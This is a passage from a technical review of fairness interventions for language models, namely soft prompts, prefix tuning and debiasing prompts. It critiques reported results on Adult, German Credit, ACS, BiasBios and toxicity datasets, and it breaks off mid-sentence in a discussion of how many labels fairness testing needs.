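The researchers turn each table row into a line of text by joining the column names and values, so part of an Adult record reads "sex: Male; age: 38; occupation: Craft-repair". They keep nine or ten features per person. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) found that the text format significantly changed both the performance and the fairness of loan decisions.

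Each record, written as a line of text, goes into a longer prompt. The prompt opens with instructions that name the task and describe typical cases, for example that people who earn over $50,000 tend to be better educated and married. A question with two permitted answers follows the record. The prompt also supplies the start of the model's reply, ending in "the answer is", so the label should come next and a program can pick the more likely of the two labels.

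Cherepanova and colleagues built the instructions by picking typical training records and having GPT-4 summarise them. The summaries contrast high earners with low earners and good credit risks with bad ones, so they must be based on true labels, even though the paper describes the setting as one with little or no labelled data.

The training settings were the same for each model and dataset, except for the batch size and learning rate. Each prompt had 50 vectors initialized from the task instructions and was trained for 20 passes through 1,000 pseudo-labeled records, in batches of 50 or 60. The penalty on the difference in average scores had a weight of 0.5 in every run.

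Sex was the only protected attribute, although the ACS records also list race. Each test set had 1,000 records, except the one for German Credit, which had about 500.

### Results on the four datasets

The parity ratio below is the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's. The equalized odds ratio compares the groups' error rates in a similar way, and 1 is perfect on both. Each cell gives the value before and after tuning:

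| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Llama 3 8B | 77% → 73% | 0.78 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.84 |
| Adult | Mistral 7B | 83% → 75% | 0.36 → 0.90 | 0.43 → 0.62 |
| German Credit | Llama 3 8B | 56% → 66% | 0.80 → 0.97 | 0.66 → 0.90 |
| German Credit | Mistral 7B | 62% → 65% | 0.82 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 |
| ACS Coverage | Llama 3 8B | 62% → 59% | 0.73 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.88 |
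| ACS Coverage | Mistral 7B | 67% → 56% | 0.49 → 0.92 | 0.26 → 0.88 |
| ACS Income | Llama 3 8B | 71% → 69% | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 0.92 |
| ACS Income | Mistral 7B | 76% → 75% | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.89 → 0.91 |

These are single results, with no measure of spread across random seeds. With 1,000 test records, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so changes of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

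Both tuned models are less accurate on Adult than a classifier that always answers "no". *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, so that classifier would be right about 76% of the time. Before tuning, Mistral was seven points above this baseline.

Raising the parity ratio probably accounts for some of the 8 points of accuracy that Mistral lost. Ding and colleagues put $50,000 at the 89th percentile of income among women, so about 11% of women earned more. Women make up about a third of the Adult records, which implies that about 30% of men earned more than $50,000. A classifier that made no mistakes would therefore have a parity ratio of about 0.36, the same as Mistral's before tuning. To reach 0.9 with the smallest loss of accuracy, it would have to label 27% of women as high earners, which would lower its accuracy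 by about 5 points.

German Credit is the only dataset on which the soft prompts raised accuracy, but they may have done so simply by making the models approve more people. About 70% of the customers in the full dataset are good risks, so a classifier that called everyone a good risk would be about 70% accurate and score 1 on both fairness ratios. Both models moved towards those values on all three measures.

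Some of the improvement in the ratio may have come from the sampling, because the researchers balanced each training batch by label. If 20% of the records in the full data are positive, a record with a 20% chance of being positive there has a 50% chance in the balanced data. Training on such batches pushes the positive rate up, which can improve the ratio without narrowing the gap. For example, rates of 20% and 10% give a ratio of 0.5, while rates of 50% and 40% give 0.8, though the gap is 10 points in both cases. A prompt trained on the same batches without the penalty would show how much of the improvement came from sampling, but the study doesn't report one. It also doesn't report separate rates for men and women for the soft prompts.

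On ACS Coverage, Mistral's accuracy fell to 56%. Ding and colleagues report that always predicting the more common answer scores 70.2% on this task across the US. Cherepanova and colleagues used only New York data, where that figure may differ, but 56% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers. Near-equal treatment of men and women isn't worth much at that accuracy, since random guessing would also treat them alike.

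The prompts barely changed parity on ACS Income. Both models started fairly close to parity, so the penalty had little influence on training. If the positive rates were 45% for men and 39% for women, for example, the penalty would add only about 0.03 to the loss. A larger penalty weight might have helped, but the researchers report only one value, 0.5.

### Choosing prompts by their parity on the test set

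Training produced a series of candidate prompts over 20 passes. The researchers estimated each candidate's accuracy on 50 labelled validation records. They reported the candidate with the best validation accuracy among those with a parity ratio of at least 0.9 on the test set. The two ACS Income prompts have parity ratios below 0.9, presumably because no candidate reached it.

The parity figures are therefore probably too optimistic. A parity ratio measured on 1,000 records is noisy, so a candidate can pass the 0.9 threshold partly by luck. Fresh records from the same population would be a fairer test. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, but choosing a prompt by its accuracy on 50 records is unreliable. The standard error is about 6 points, so the chosen prompt may not be the most accurate one.

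There is a reasonable case for the procedure, because demographic parity can be measured without true labels. A bank could measure it on the applications it is about to decide and use the result to choose a prompt. That result would describe only those applicants, not next month's.

This kind of selection also favours methods with more candidates. The search for written instructions ran for 100 rounds and the search over examples covered 36 settings, so both had more chances than the soft prompts to pass the threshold by luck.

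### Equal rates with unequal errors

For Llama on Adult, parity improved from 0.78 to 0.94 while the equalized odds ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The same conflict appears with the other methods. The clearest case is Mistral on ACS Income with chosen examples, where accuracy stayed at 76% and parity rose from 0.86 to 0.99, but the equalized odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59, a decline that accuracy and parity alone would not reveal.

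The conflict comes from the difference in true incomes. Suppose 30% of men and 11% of women are high earners, and a classifier gives the positive label to 30% of each group, including 80% of the high earners in each. Among 100 men, it correctly labels 24 of the 30 high earners and mislabels 6 of the other 70, a false positive rate of 9%. Among 100 women, it correctly labels about 9 of the 11 high earners and has to mislabel about 21 of the other 89 to reach 30%, a false positive rate of 24%. The classifier satisfies parity exactly, but low-earning women are nearly three times as likely as low-earning men to be mislabeled.

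Ding and colleagues saw a similar tension in a reconstruction of the Adult data. With one training method that enforced parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as they raised the income threshold.

Equalized odds improved in six of the eight soft-prompt results, which can happen when most of the original model's mistakes disadvantage women. But the equalized odds ratio doesn't show which group is worse off. On Adult, Mistral's ratio rose from 0.43 to 0.62, and the group with the higher false positive rate may have switched from men to women. The largest improvement, on ACS Coverage, came with accuracy close to guessing.

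### Training on the model's own answers

Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that the pseudo-labels and the method's sensitivity to its settings may explain the soft prompts' weak trade-off, but they didn't test either explanation. Adult, German Credit and ACS all come with true labels, so repeating the training with the correct labels for the same 1,000 records would show how much the pseudo-labels contribute to the weak trade-off.

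Errors in the pseudo-labels could do a lot of harm. Llama was 56% accurate on German Credit before tuning, so if it did about as well on the training records, about 44% of its pseudo-labels there were wrong. On Adult the figure would be about 23%. If Llama labels a woman who earns $60,000 a low earner, her pseudo-label is "no", and the task loss penalises the prompt for classifying her correctly. The fairness penalty can raise women's scores as a group, but it contains no information about which women earn more, so training can preserve Llama's old mistakes and add new ones.

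More pseudo-labelled records wouldn't fix this. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split the expected error of a classifier trained on a language model's labels into two parts:

$$\text{Error} \approx \text{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat P)\right]$$

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. $P$ stands for the true label probabilities, $P_S$ for those of the labelling model and $\hat P$ for those of the trained classifier. Extra data shrinks only the second part, the gap between the classifier and the labelling model. A soft prompt trained on its own model's answers nearly matches the labelling model from the start, so almost all its error is in the first part.

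Lu and Smith also trained a small classifier on labels from a 7-billion-parameter model. On a dataset of abusive tweets, its accuracy was 84%, compared with 91% when it was trained on the correct labels. Both the labelling model and the classifier did consistently worse on the rarer classes.

Pseudo-labels can also help some groups more than others. *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) studied classifiers that start from a few true labels and train on pseudo-labels for the rest of the data. It derived an upper bound on a group's final error, whose main term is the starting model's error on that group multiplied by the share of the data with pseudo-labels. In the soft-prompt training, that share is 100%.

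Zhu and colleagues measured the accuracy gained from pseudo-labels on Jigsaw comments as a share of the gain from full true labels. With 400 labelled comments, the share was 29% for harmless comments mentioning white people and −8% for harmless comments mentioning Black people, so pseudo-labels made the classifier less accurate on the second group. The pattern reversed for toxic comments, with −10% for those mentioning white people and 22% for those mentioning Black people, so the same group does not always lose accuracy.

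*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) reports that when one group's labels are noisy, using them to enforce parity constraints can reduce accuracy for the group whose labels are correct. A demographic parity penalty avoids part of this problem because it doesn't use labels, so label errors directly affect only the task loss.

An equalized odds penalty would not work with pseudo-labels. These labels are the untuned model's own answers, so its measured false positive and false negative rates would be zero for every group, even where it is wrong. The penalty would then push the tuned model's predictions back towards those of the original model. Cherepanova and colleagues note that adapting the method to equalized odds requires labelled data.

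### Written instructions, chosen examples and self-refinement

The study's other three methods leave the model's weights alone and need no trained vectors.

The first method searches for a written instruction. The model proposes a one-sentence fairness instruction, a program tests it, and the model then writes a new one based on the scores of some earlier attempts. Instructions that the researchers wrote by hand, such as telling the model to ignore sex, didn't work consistently across models. One optimised instruction told Mistral to give women the high-income label with a probability 3% higher than men's, and it produced a parity ratio of 0.98 on ACS Income. A similar instruction with 1% produced 0.86. A model that judges one person at a time has no obvious way to carry out either instruction, and Cherepanova and colleagues say it isn't always clear why an instruction works.

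The second method shows the model worked examples before each record. The examples are the most similar people of the same sex, with pseudo-labels as answers, and the researchers control how many of those answers are positive. Showing Llama more positive examples for women on the Adult dataset raised women's positive rate until it passed men's. Randomly chosen examples had no such effect. The method gives fine control, but the operator has to know each person's sex and choose different examples for men and women. A soft prompt is the same for everyone, although here the record still lists the person's sex.

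In the third method, self-refinement, a larger model makes predictions for 40 people at once, compares the rates of positive predictions for men and women, and changes some answers if the rates differ by more than 15%. A person's result can therefore depend on who else is in the batch. With Claude Sonnet on Adult, parity rose from 0.50 to 0.98 and accuracy fell from 79% to 73%. On ACS Coverage, parity got worse with both Claude and Llama 3 70B.

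The next table compares the first two methods with soft prompts. Each cell gives accuracy, then the parity ratio:

| Dataset and model | Soft prompt | Written instruction | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, Llama | 73%, 0.94 | 77%, 0.94 | 76%, 0.94 |
| Adult, Mistral | 75%, 0.90 | 81%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.93 |
| German Credit, Llama | 66%, 0.97 | 57%, 0.95 | 63%, 0.91 |
| German Credit, Mistral | 65%, 0.97 | 70%, 0.90 | 57%, 0.95 |
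| ACS Coverage, Llama | 59%, 0.97 | 67%, 0.96 | 61%, 0.96 |
| ACS Coverage, Mistral | 56%, 0.92 | 66%, 0.94 | 66%, 0.93 |
| ACS Income, Llama | 69%, 0.89 | 74%, 0.92 | 73%, 0.90 |
| ACS Income, Mistral | 75%, 0.85 | 71%, 0.92 | 76%, 0.99 |

Chosen examples were more accurate than soft prompts everywhere except on German Credit, where the soft prompts may have led only because they approved more people. Written instructions were also more accurate than soft prompts in six of the eight rows, but one of those doesn't really count, because no instruction brought Mistral close to parity on Adult.

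Soft prompts also take the most compute to train. Cherepanova and colleagues report about 120 GPU hours per model and dataset, compared with 35 for the search for written instructions and 60 for one run of the examples method. The examples method takes more compute to run, though, because the examples lengthen every query.

The researchers also trained decision trees, a conventional type of model, on 50 labelled records with a parity constraint. The trees were at least as accurate as the soft-prompted model in all eight cases but less fair in seven, so the accuracies weren't compared at equal parity. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, a larger comparison, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that conventional fairness methods generally beat language models given instructions and examples, but they didn't test soft prompts.

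Cherepanova and colleagues recommend written instructions and chosen examples for general use, and suggest that soft prompts may suit smaller models. They tested soft prompts only on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their results can't confirm this. Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning for accuracy fell further behind full retraining as models got smaller, which suggests some caution. The best argument for using soft prompts with small models is that these models may be bad at following a fairness instruction, and training vectors doesn't rely on that ability. Mistral's results on Adult fit this argument, with a parity ratio of 0.55 for the best written instruction and 0.90 for the soft prompt.

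## Experiments with debiasing prompts trained on word lists and swapped text

The fairness penalties in the toxicity and census experiments act directly on gaps in a classifier's predictions, and they need a group label for each training example. A second family of methods trains a prompt to weaken stereotypes in the language model itself, such as a tendency to predict "he" near "doctor". Most of these methods need only a list of group words. Researchers hope that a classifier built on a less stereotyped model will also treat groups more equally, but only some of the studies test this.

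### Swapping the group words in a sentence

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training texts with the group words swapped. In an example from Xie and Lukasiewicz, it adds "She is a doctor" to training data that contains "He is a doctor".

BERT learns by predicting hidden words. Suppose that in the original texts, "he" comes before "is a doctor" 80% of the time and "she" 20%. When the first word is hidden, BERT gets the lowest loss by giving "he" a probability of 0.8. After the swap, every such sentence appears in both versions, so each word is correct half the time. The old probabilities now give an average loss of 0.92, while a probability of 0.5 for each word gives 0.69. If the model's weights are frozen, only the prompt can make this change. The training uses the ordinary word prediction loss, without a fairness penalty or task labels.

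Swapping is harder with three or more groups. "A church stands beside the mosque" can become "A mosque stands beside the synagogue", but replacing each word independently might produce "A mosque stands beside the mosque". Xie and Lukasiewicz avoid this by reassigning all the groups in a text at once, so that two groups never merge into one. A text that mentions two of three religions has five possible swaps, of which they sample two.

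### Stereotype scores for BERT and GPT-2

Xie and Lukasiewicz trained prompts for frozen BERT and GPT-2 models on English Wikipedia with swapped copies added. They measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotyped sentence. StereoSet is scored the same way, but compares stereotyped and anti-stereotyped completions of a sentence. The ideal score on both tests is 50, which is also what random choice would produce.

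These are the gender scores, averaged over five random seeds for each trained method:

| Method | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | BERT, StereoSet | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.25 | 60.28 | 56.87 | 62.65 |
| Soft prompt, 16 vectors | 57.56 | 58.07 | 54.12 | 61.30 |
| Prefix tuning | 53.59 | 57.82 | 54.73 | 61.35 |
| Adapters | 51.68 | 56.04 | 52.29 | 60.33 |
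| Retraining all weights | 56.11 | 56.43 | 55.88 | 61.88 |

The soft prompt left BERT's CrowS-Pairs score essentially unchanged but significantly reduced the other three scores. Adapters did best on every measure, though they had about 25 times as many trainable parameters as the prompt. On GPT-2, the prompt did about as well as prefix tuning, which also had far more parameters.

The changes are small in absolute terms. CrowS-Pairs has 262 gender pairs, so GPT-2's improvement of 2.75 points is a net change in preference on about seven pairs. The five seeds don't show whether the improvement would hold for other sentences.

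Race and religion were harder. Sixteen vectors were not enough, so Xie and Lukasiewicz used 192 or 384:

| Bias | Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | BERT | 62.33 → 58.25 | 57.03 → 58.17 |
| Race | GPT-2 | 59.69 → 58.76 | 58.90 → 57.72 |
| Religion | BERT | 62.86 → 83.05 | 59.70 → 60.07 |
| Religion | GPT-2 | 62.86 → 58.29 | 63.26 → 64.89 |

The prompt made BERT's religious bias on CrowS-Pairs much worse. BERT preferred the stereotyped sentence in about 87 of 105 pairs, up from 66. Prefix tuning, adapters and full retraining also raised this score, but by less, which suggests that the swapped text is part of the problem. Xie and Lukasiewicz suspect the word lists, which are shorter for race and religion and contain more words with several meanings. For instance, a race list that replaces "black" with "Asian" turns "black coffee" into "Asian coffee".

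None of these scores measures a classifier's group gap. The study's closest test is WinoBias, in which the model decides which of two people a pronoun refers to. On its harder sentences, BERT with a tuned prompt had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) of 56.6 when the right answer fitted a gender stereotype and 53.3 when it didn't. That 3.2-point gap is close to the 2.9 points from full retraining but much larger than the 0.5 from adapters. However, all three figures come from single runs.

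### A frozen prompt inside a retrained model

Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023), in *PEFTDebias*, did measure classifiers, using a procedure with two stages:

1. They froze BERT and trained a prompt on swapped text, much as Xie and Lukasiewicz did.
2. They froze the prompt, attached it to BERT, and trained BERT's own weights on the labelled task.

The second stage keeps the prompt fixed and trains the model's weights, the reverse of usual prompt tuning. It tests whether a fixed prompt can keep a model from picking up bias during training, so the results don't show what a prompt can do for a frozen model.

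Agarwal and colleagues trained one prompt for gender on the biographies in BiasBios, and another for race on posts from the social network Gab. They used each prompt on the task it came from and then reused it on a new dataset:

| Task | Measure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations (BiasBios) | Accuracy | 81.29% | 81.10% |
| | Gender gap in true positive rates | 13.05 | 11.98 |
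| Hate speech (Gab) | F1 | 68.76 | 67.15 |
| | False positive difference | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| Reused on MNLI | Accuracy | 80.52% | 80.01% |
| | Share of neutral answers (ideal is 1) | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Reused on a second hate speech set | F1 | 91.06 | 91.20 |
| | False positive difference | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The true positive rate here is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. The false positive difference compares harmless posts that mention racial groups with harmless posts overall. This difference roughly halved on the Gab data, but F1 fell by 1.6 points.

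Agarwal and colleagues report no repeated runs, which matters most for the small improvement on BiasBios. Dong and colleagues trained BERT on the same task three times and found that a similar measure of the gap had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If Agarwal and colleagues' results vary as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a fall of 1.1 points could be luck. The prompt also overcorrected in some occupations, reversing the gap for poets and accountants. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples.

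A useful control would be to attach an untrained prompt, freeze it and retrain BERT in the same way. Without this, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the swapped text and how much from the extra fixed vectors in the input.

The transfer result on MNLI is also hard to interpret. Models trained on MNLI classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The bias test uses pairs such as "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel", for which the right label is always "neutral". BERT predicted "neutral" only 2% of the time without the prompt and 21% with it. But in a similar test by Dong and colleagues, BERT trained on a similar dataset predicted "neutral" 87% of the time. A difference that large suggests that something else about the training or scoring differed. On the second hate speech set, the prompt did not change the main gap. On template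 sentences, the false positive difference fell from an already small 0.03 to 0.00.

### Why the two studies disagree about BERT

The gender prompt in *PEFTDebias* cut BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 57.25 to 51.91 after the first stage, when the model's weights were still frozen. With Xie and Lukasiewicz's prompt, the same model scored 57.56 on the same test.

Variation between random seeds probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The five runs in Xie and Lukasiewicz's study had a standard deviation of 1.41, so 51.91 is about four standard deviations below their average. But it is a single result on 262 pairs, and the improvement amounts to 14 of them.

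The training text is a more likely reason. In biographies, pronouns often appear near descriptions of someone's work, so swapping the pronouns directly targets the link between gender and occupation. Far fewer sentences in a random sample of Wikipedia would contain both.

Prompt size may matter too. Xie and Lukasiewicz trained 12,288 parameters, or 16 vectors, while Agarwal and colleagues gave every method about 1% of BERT's parameters, or roughly 1.1 million. That would take over 1,400 input vectors, and BERT accepts only 512 positions. Agarwal and colleagues describe their prompt as vectors in the input sequence, but its size implies that it also had vectors in other layers or included parameters used only in training. Either way, the two studies may not have tested the same method. Training a 16-vector prompt on the biographies, with several seeds, would show whether the text alone explains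 the different results.

### Learning the task and the swaps together

Co²PT, the prefix-tuning method of Dong and colleagues, is the most relevant of these methods to fairness in a frozen classifier. It keeps BERT frozen throughout and trains 20 vectors per layer jointly on the task loss and the contrastive loss for swapped pairs.

The results below are averages over three runs. The gaps are in percentage points:

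| Method | BiasBios accuracy | Overall gender gap | Typical gap within an occupation | Language inference accuracy | Neutral answers (ideal is 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all weights retrained | 83.0% | 2.8 | 11.9 | 90.9% | 87% |
| Ordinary prefix tuning | 82.0% | 3.2 | 12.9 | 89.8% | 81% |
| Co²PT | 82.4% | 2.5 | 12.3 | 88.6% | 97% |

Ordinary prefix tuning gave larger gaps than retraining all the weights on these two tests and a third that compares similarity scores. Freezing the model therefore doesn't stop the classifier from learning bias in the task data.

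Co²PT reduced the overall gap on BiasBios by more than the variation between runs would explain. The gap within occupations (a root mean square over all 28) fell by only 0.6 points, about one standard deviation, and remained larger than retrained BERT's. The two measures can differ because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall figure. For example, a classifier can have a small overall gap while misclassifying male nurses more often than female nurses and female surgeons more often than male surgeons.

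On language inference, the share of neutral answers rose from 81% to 97%, but accuracy on the ordinary test fell by 1.2 points. A model that always answered "neutral" would get a perfect bias score, so part of the gain could come from the model giving that answer more readily.

One of Dong and colleagues' controls suggests that swapping gender words explains only part of the improvement. In the similarity test, they replaced the swapped copy with a second encoding of the same text, which differed only in random noise. The full method reduced the average difference between sentences about men and women from 0.321 to 0.058, and the control still reduced it to 0.161. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on swapping gender words. The contrastive loss may make the model less sensitive to small changes of any kind, including a change from "man" to "woman".

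### Mixing a task prompt with a debiasing prompt

In *Mitigate Extrinsic Social Bias in Pre-trained Language Models via Continuous Prompts Adjustment*, Dai, Gu and colleagues (2024) use no word lists but need a group label for each training text. Their method, CPAD, first trains the language model's weights and a task prompt together. It then freezes the model and trains a separate debiasing prompt for each attribute, such as race or age.

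To train a debiasing prompt, CPAD averages the model's outputs over the texts from each group. Let $O$ be the output for one text, $c_+$ the average for its own group and $c_-$ the average for the other group. The loss is

$$\max\big(\|O - c_-\| - \|O - c_+\| + 1,\; 0\big)$$

If a text's output is at distance 3 from its own group's average and 5 from the other's, the loss is 3. It reaches zero once the output is closer to the other group's average by at least 1. The prompt thus learns to make each text look as if it came from the other group. For the final classifier, CPAD blends the two prompts:

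$$h = (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, h_{\text{debias}}$$

Raising $\alpha$ usually narrowed the gaps and lowered accuracy. Near 0.9, Dai and colleagues found that the model could break down altogether.

They report the gap in true positive rates plus the gap in true negative rates. The table compares the task prompt alone with the blended version, and the last column gives that sum:

| Task and attribute | Accuracy | Accuracy, one group | Accuracy, the other group | Sum of gaps |
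|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, race | 87.6% → 86.3% | 90.7% → 88.7% | 81.9% → 81.9% | 13.3 → 10.2 |
| Sentiment, race | 79.8% → 72.6% | 77.3% → 73.6% | 82.4% → 71.6% | 56.0 → 41.3 |
| Numeracy, race | 70.7% → 70.9% | 76.5% → 78.6% | 67.6% → 66.8% | 25.7 → 19.1 |
| Numeracy, age | 70.7% → 70.9% | 69.0% → 71.7% | 71.1% → 70.7% | 10.0 → 3.4 |

The best result was on the numeracy task, in which the classifier uses people's written answers to predict how good they are with numbers. The sums of gaps for race and age both fell with no loss of overall accuracy, although the difference in accuracy between racial groups grew from 8.8 to 11.8 points.

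The hate speech result is less encouraging because the gap narrowed only when the classifier got worse for the group it had served better. Accuracy for the other group stayed exactly the same. For every method, the published gap in true positive rates equals the difference in accuracy, and the gap in true negative rates is half that difference. Readers therefore can't tell from these figures whether the classifier wrongly flags one group's harmless tweets more often, which is the main concern in moderation. A test that predicts the author's group from the model's output was correct 77% of the time after debiasing, down from 78%.

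On sentiment, CPAD lowered accuracy by seven points and made the classifier worse for both groups. Dai and colleagues suggest that the original model relied on links between race and sentiment that also held in the test data. This is plausible because they built the dataset so that 70% of the positive tweets and 30% of the negative ones came from one group. Removing the model's reliance on this link lowers accuracy on this test set, but might not on data without the link.

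### Which parts stay frozen

*ADEPT* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) kept a large version of BERT frozen and trained a prompt on lists of gendered and neutral words. One term of the loss makes words such as "uncle" and "aunt" equally close to neutral words such as "science", and a second keeps the model's representations close to the originals. The prompt has 40 vectors and 1.97 million parameters. Forty vectors at the input would have only about 41,000 parameters, so ADEPT also adds vectors inside the layers.

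ADEPT moved the CrowS-Pairs score from 55.73 to 48.85 and the StereoSet gender score from 59.66 to 56.02. On a test of links between gender and maths or arts, where 0 is ideal, the score went from 0.42 to −0.57, so the association reversed and grew. Yang and colleagues then retrained BERT on four language tasks to check that it still worked well, but they didn't measure gaps between groups on those tasks.

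The methods freeze different things at different times:

| Study | While the prompt learns to reduce bias | While the system learns the task | Measures a classifier's group gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Lukasiewicz | Model frozen | No classifier in the main experiments | No |
| Yang and colleagues (ADEPT) | Model frozen | Model trained, prompt either fixed or trained | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues (PEFTDebias) | Model frozen | Model trained, prompt frozen | Yes |
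| Dong and colleagues (Co²PT) | Model frozen | Model frozen, both goals trained at once | Yes |
| Dai and colleagues (CPAD) | Model frozen after task training | Model and task prompt trained first | Yes |

None of these studies takes a prompt trained only to weaken stereotypes, attaches it to a finished classifier and compares the group gaps before and after. That experiment would take little compute, and it would directly test the hope behind these methods that weakening stereotypes also narrows group gaps.

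### Do stereotype scores predict a classifier's gaps?

Studies that report only stereotype scores are useful here only if those scores predict how a classifier treats groups. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared such scores with measures of bias in applications across hundreds of trained models based on word embeddings (fixed vectors for words). They found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages, and urged researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

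Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, found much the same for BERT and its relatives. They made three debiased versions of each of seven models and ranked all 28 models by stereotype scores and by gaps on tasks. The rank correlation between CrowS-Pairs and the gender gap on BiasBios was −0.17, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This was not significantly different from zero, so a better CrowS-Pairs score did not indicate a smaller gap. However, StereoSet had a significant correlation of 0.53 with bias in a sentence similarity task, which fell to 0.38 after the models were trained on that task.

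Kaneko and colleagues argue that debiased models relearn bias from task data. BiasBios, for example, contains 35,412 masculine words and 20,720 feminine ones. The labels can also carry bias, for instance if annotators mark "A nurse is walking" as implying "A woman is walking". When Kaneko and colleagues tested two of the models and their debiased versions every 500 steps during training, the bias scores rose on all three tasks.

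The newer experiments show similar mismatches. In *PEFTDebias*, adapters and LoRA improved BERT's CrowS-Pairs score to 53.8 and 54.2, but the gender gap on BiasBios was slightly larger than with no debiasing. Sparse fine-tuning, which trains a small subset of the weights, improved CrowS-Pairs least but had nearly the smallest gap. Agarwal and colleagues still see a positive correlation between the two stages, and their hate speech results fit this better. Dong and colleagues found that Auto-Debias, which does well on a stereotype test, had a larger gap than ordinary BERT on sentence similarity (0.312 against 0.282).

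Defenders of stereotype scores reply that many of these comparisons measure two different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) makes this criticism of earlier work on word embeddings and proposes taking the words for the stereotype test from the task's own dataset. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a measure of bias inside the model correlated strongly with task gaps when both used the same dataset, but showed no correlation ($r^2 = 0.025$) when it was computed on a different one.

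The choice of test also matters. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several stereotype measures with gaps on BiasBios for five models. Some measures correlated strongly with those gaps, but CrowS-Pairs less so.

These replies explain why the correlations are weak, but they don't justify relying on the scores that the prompt studies use. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet are general collections of sentences. An operator would be using them to predict gaps on a different dataset, and *Choose Your Lenses* found no correlation in that situation.

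A reply more relevant to frozen models is *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), which measures bias the same way before and after a model is adapted by prompting. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), which also uses a shared measure, finds that bias in the original model does carry over to the prompted task. This makes sense if relearning during retraining breaks the link, since prompting leaves the weights unchanged. It gives some reason to expect that weakening a stereotype in a frozen model would affect a classifier built on it. But the finding doesn't show that a particular reduction in bias will carry over too, and a lower score on sentences about doctors and nurses may have little to do with how often a filter removes harmless comments about Muslims.

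## Tests with less data, new models and new conditions

Most experiments with fairness prompts train and test the prompt on the same model, with data from the same source. An operator will often have fewer labelled examples than the researchers did, and may keep using a prompt after the model or the population has changed.

### Training on 450 comments

Zhang and colleagues repeated their toxicity experiment with smaller and smaller parts of the 45,180 tuning comments. These are the results for equalized odds, on which the filter scores 0.054 without a prompt, with 92.3% accuracy:

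| Tuning comments | Soft prompt: accuracy | Bias score | Adversarial fine-tuning: accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45,180 (all) | 91.7% | 0.011 | 88.8% | 0.000 |
| 22,590 (50%) | 92.2% | 0.018 | 91.9% | 0.053 |
| 9,036 (20%) | 91.7% | 0.017 | 91.9% | 0.061 |
| 4,518 (10%) | 91.7% | 0.025 | 91.8% | 0.056 |
| 452 (1%) | 91.8% | 0.033 | 92.0% | 0.060 |
| 45 (0.1%) | 92.1% | 0.044 | 92.1% | 0.060 |

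The soft prompt trained on 452 comments achieved about half the improvement of the one trained on the full set. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the fairness penalty, because a prompt trained on all the comments without a penalty scored 0.040, and the 0.033 in the table has a standard deviation of 0.017 over three runs.

Demographic parity held up better, with a score of 0.003 using 1% of the comments and 0.002 using all of them, compared with 0.036 for the original filter. One likely reason is that every comment helps estimate how often the filter flags a group, but only toxic comments help estimate how often it misses abuse. A set of 452 comments contains about 50 toxic ones, spread over all the groups, and a set of 45 contains about five.

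With 0.1% of the data, most of the improvement disappeared. The reported standard deviation in accuracy at this level is 18 percentage points, another of the study's impossible values.

Fine-tuning did much worse with less data, but the comparison used only one penalty weight per method. At the weight used for equalized odds, the filter fine-tuned on all the data had probably stopped flagging anything. The parity results are a fairer comparison, because fine-tuning on all the comments gave a working filter with a score of 0.007. With half the comments, the score was 0.044, worse than with no treatment. This sudden change suggests that the training was unstable or stopped too early, and a different penalty weight or more passes through the data might have helped.

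The method also used more labelled data than the small tuning sets suggest. Zhang and colleagues chose which version of each prompt to keep by its bias score on 45,180 validation comments, and they don't mention using fewer in the reduced-data runs. If they used them all, the "1%" prompt was selected using 100 times as many labelled comments as it was trained on.

### Which labels each step needs

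A fairness prompt can need labels for the task, labels for the group, or both, depending on the step:

| Step | True task labels | Group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | Yes, or pseudo-labels | No |
| Penalty for demographic parity | No | Yes |
| Penalty for gaps in error rates | Yes | Yes |
| Contrastive loss on swapped texts | No | No, but it needs a word list |
| Testing for demographic parity | No | Yes |
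| Testing for gaps in error rates | Yes | Yes |

Testing can easily need more labelled examples than training. Suppose two groups have false positive rates near 5%, and an operator wants to know the difference to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The number of harmless texts needed from each group is

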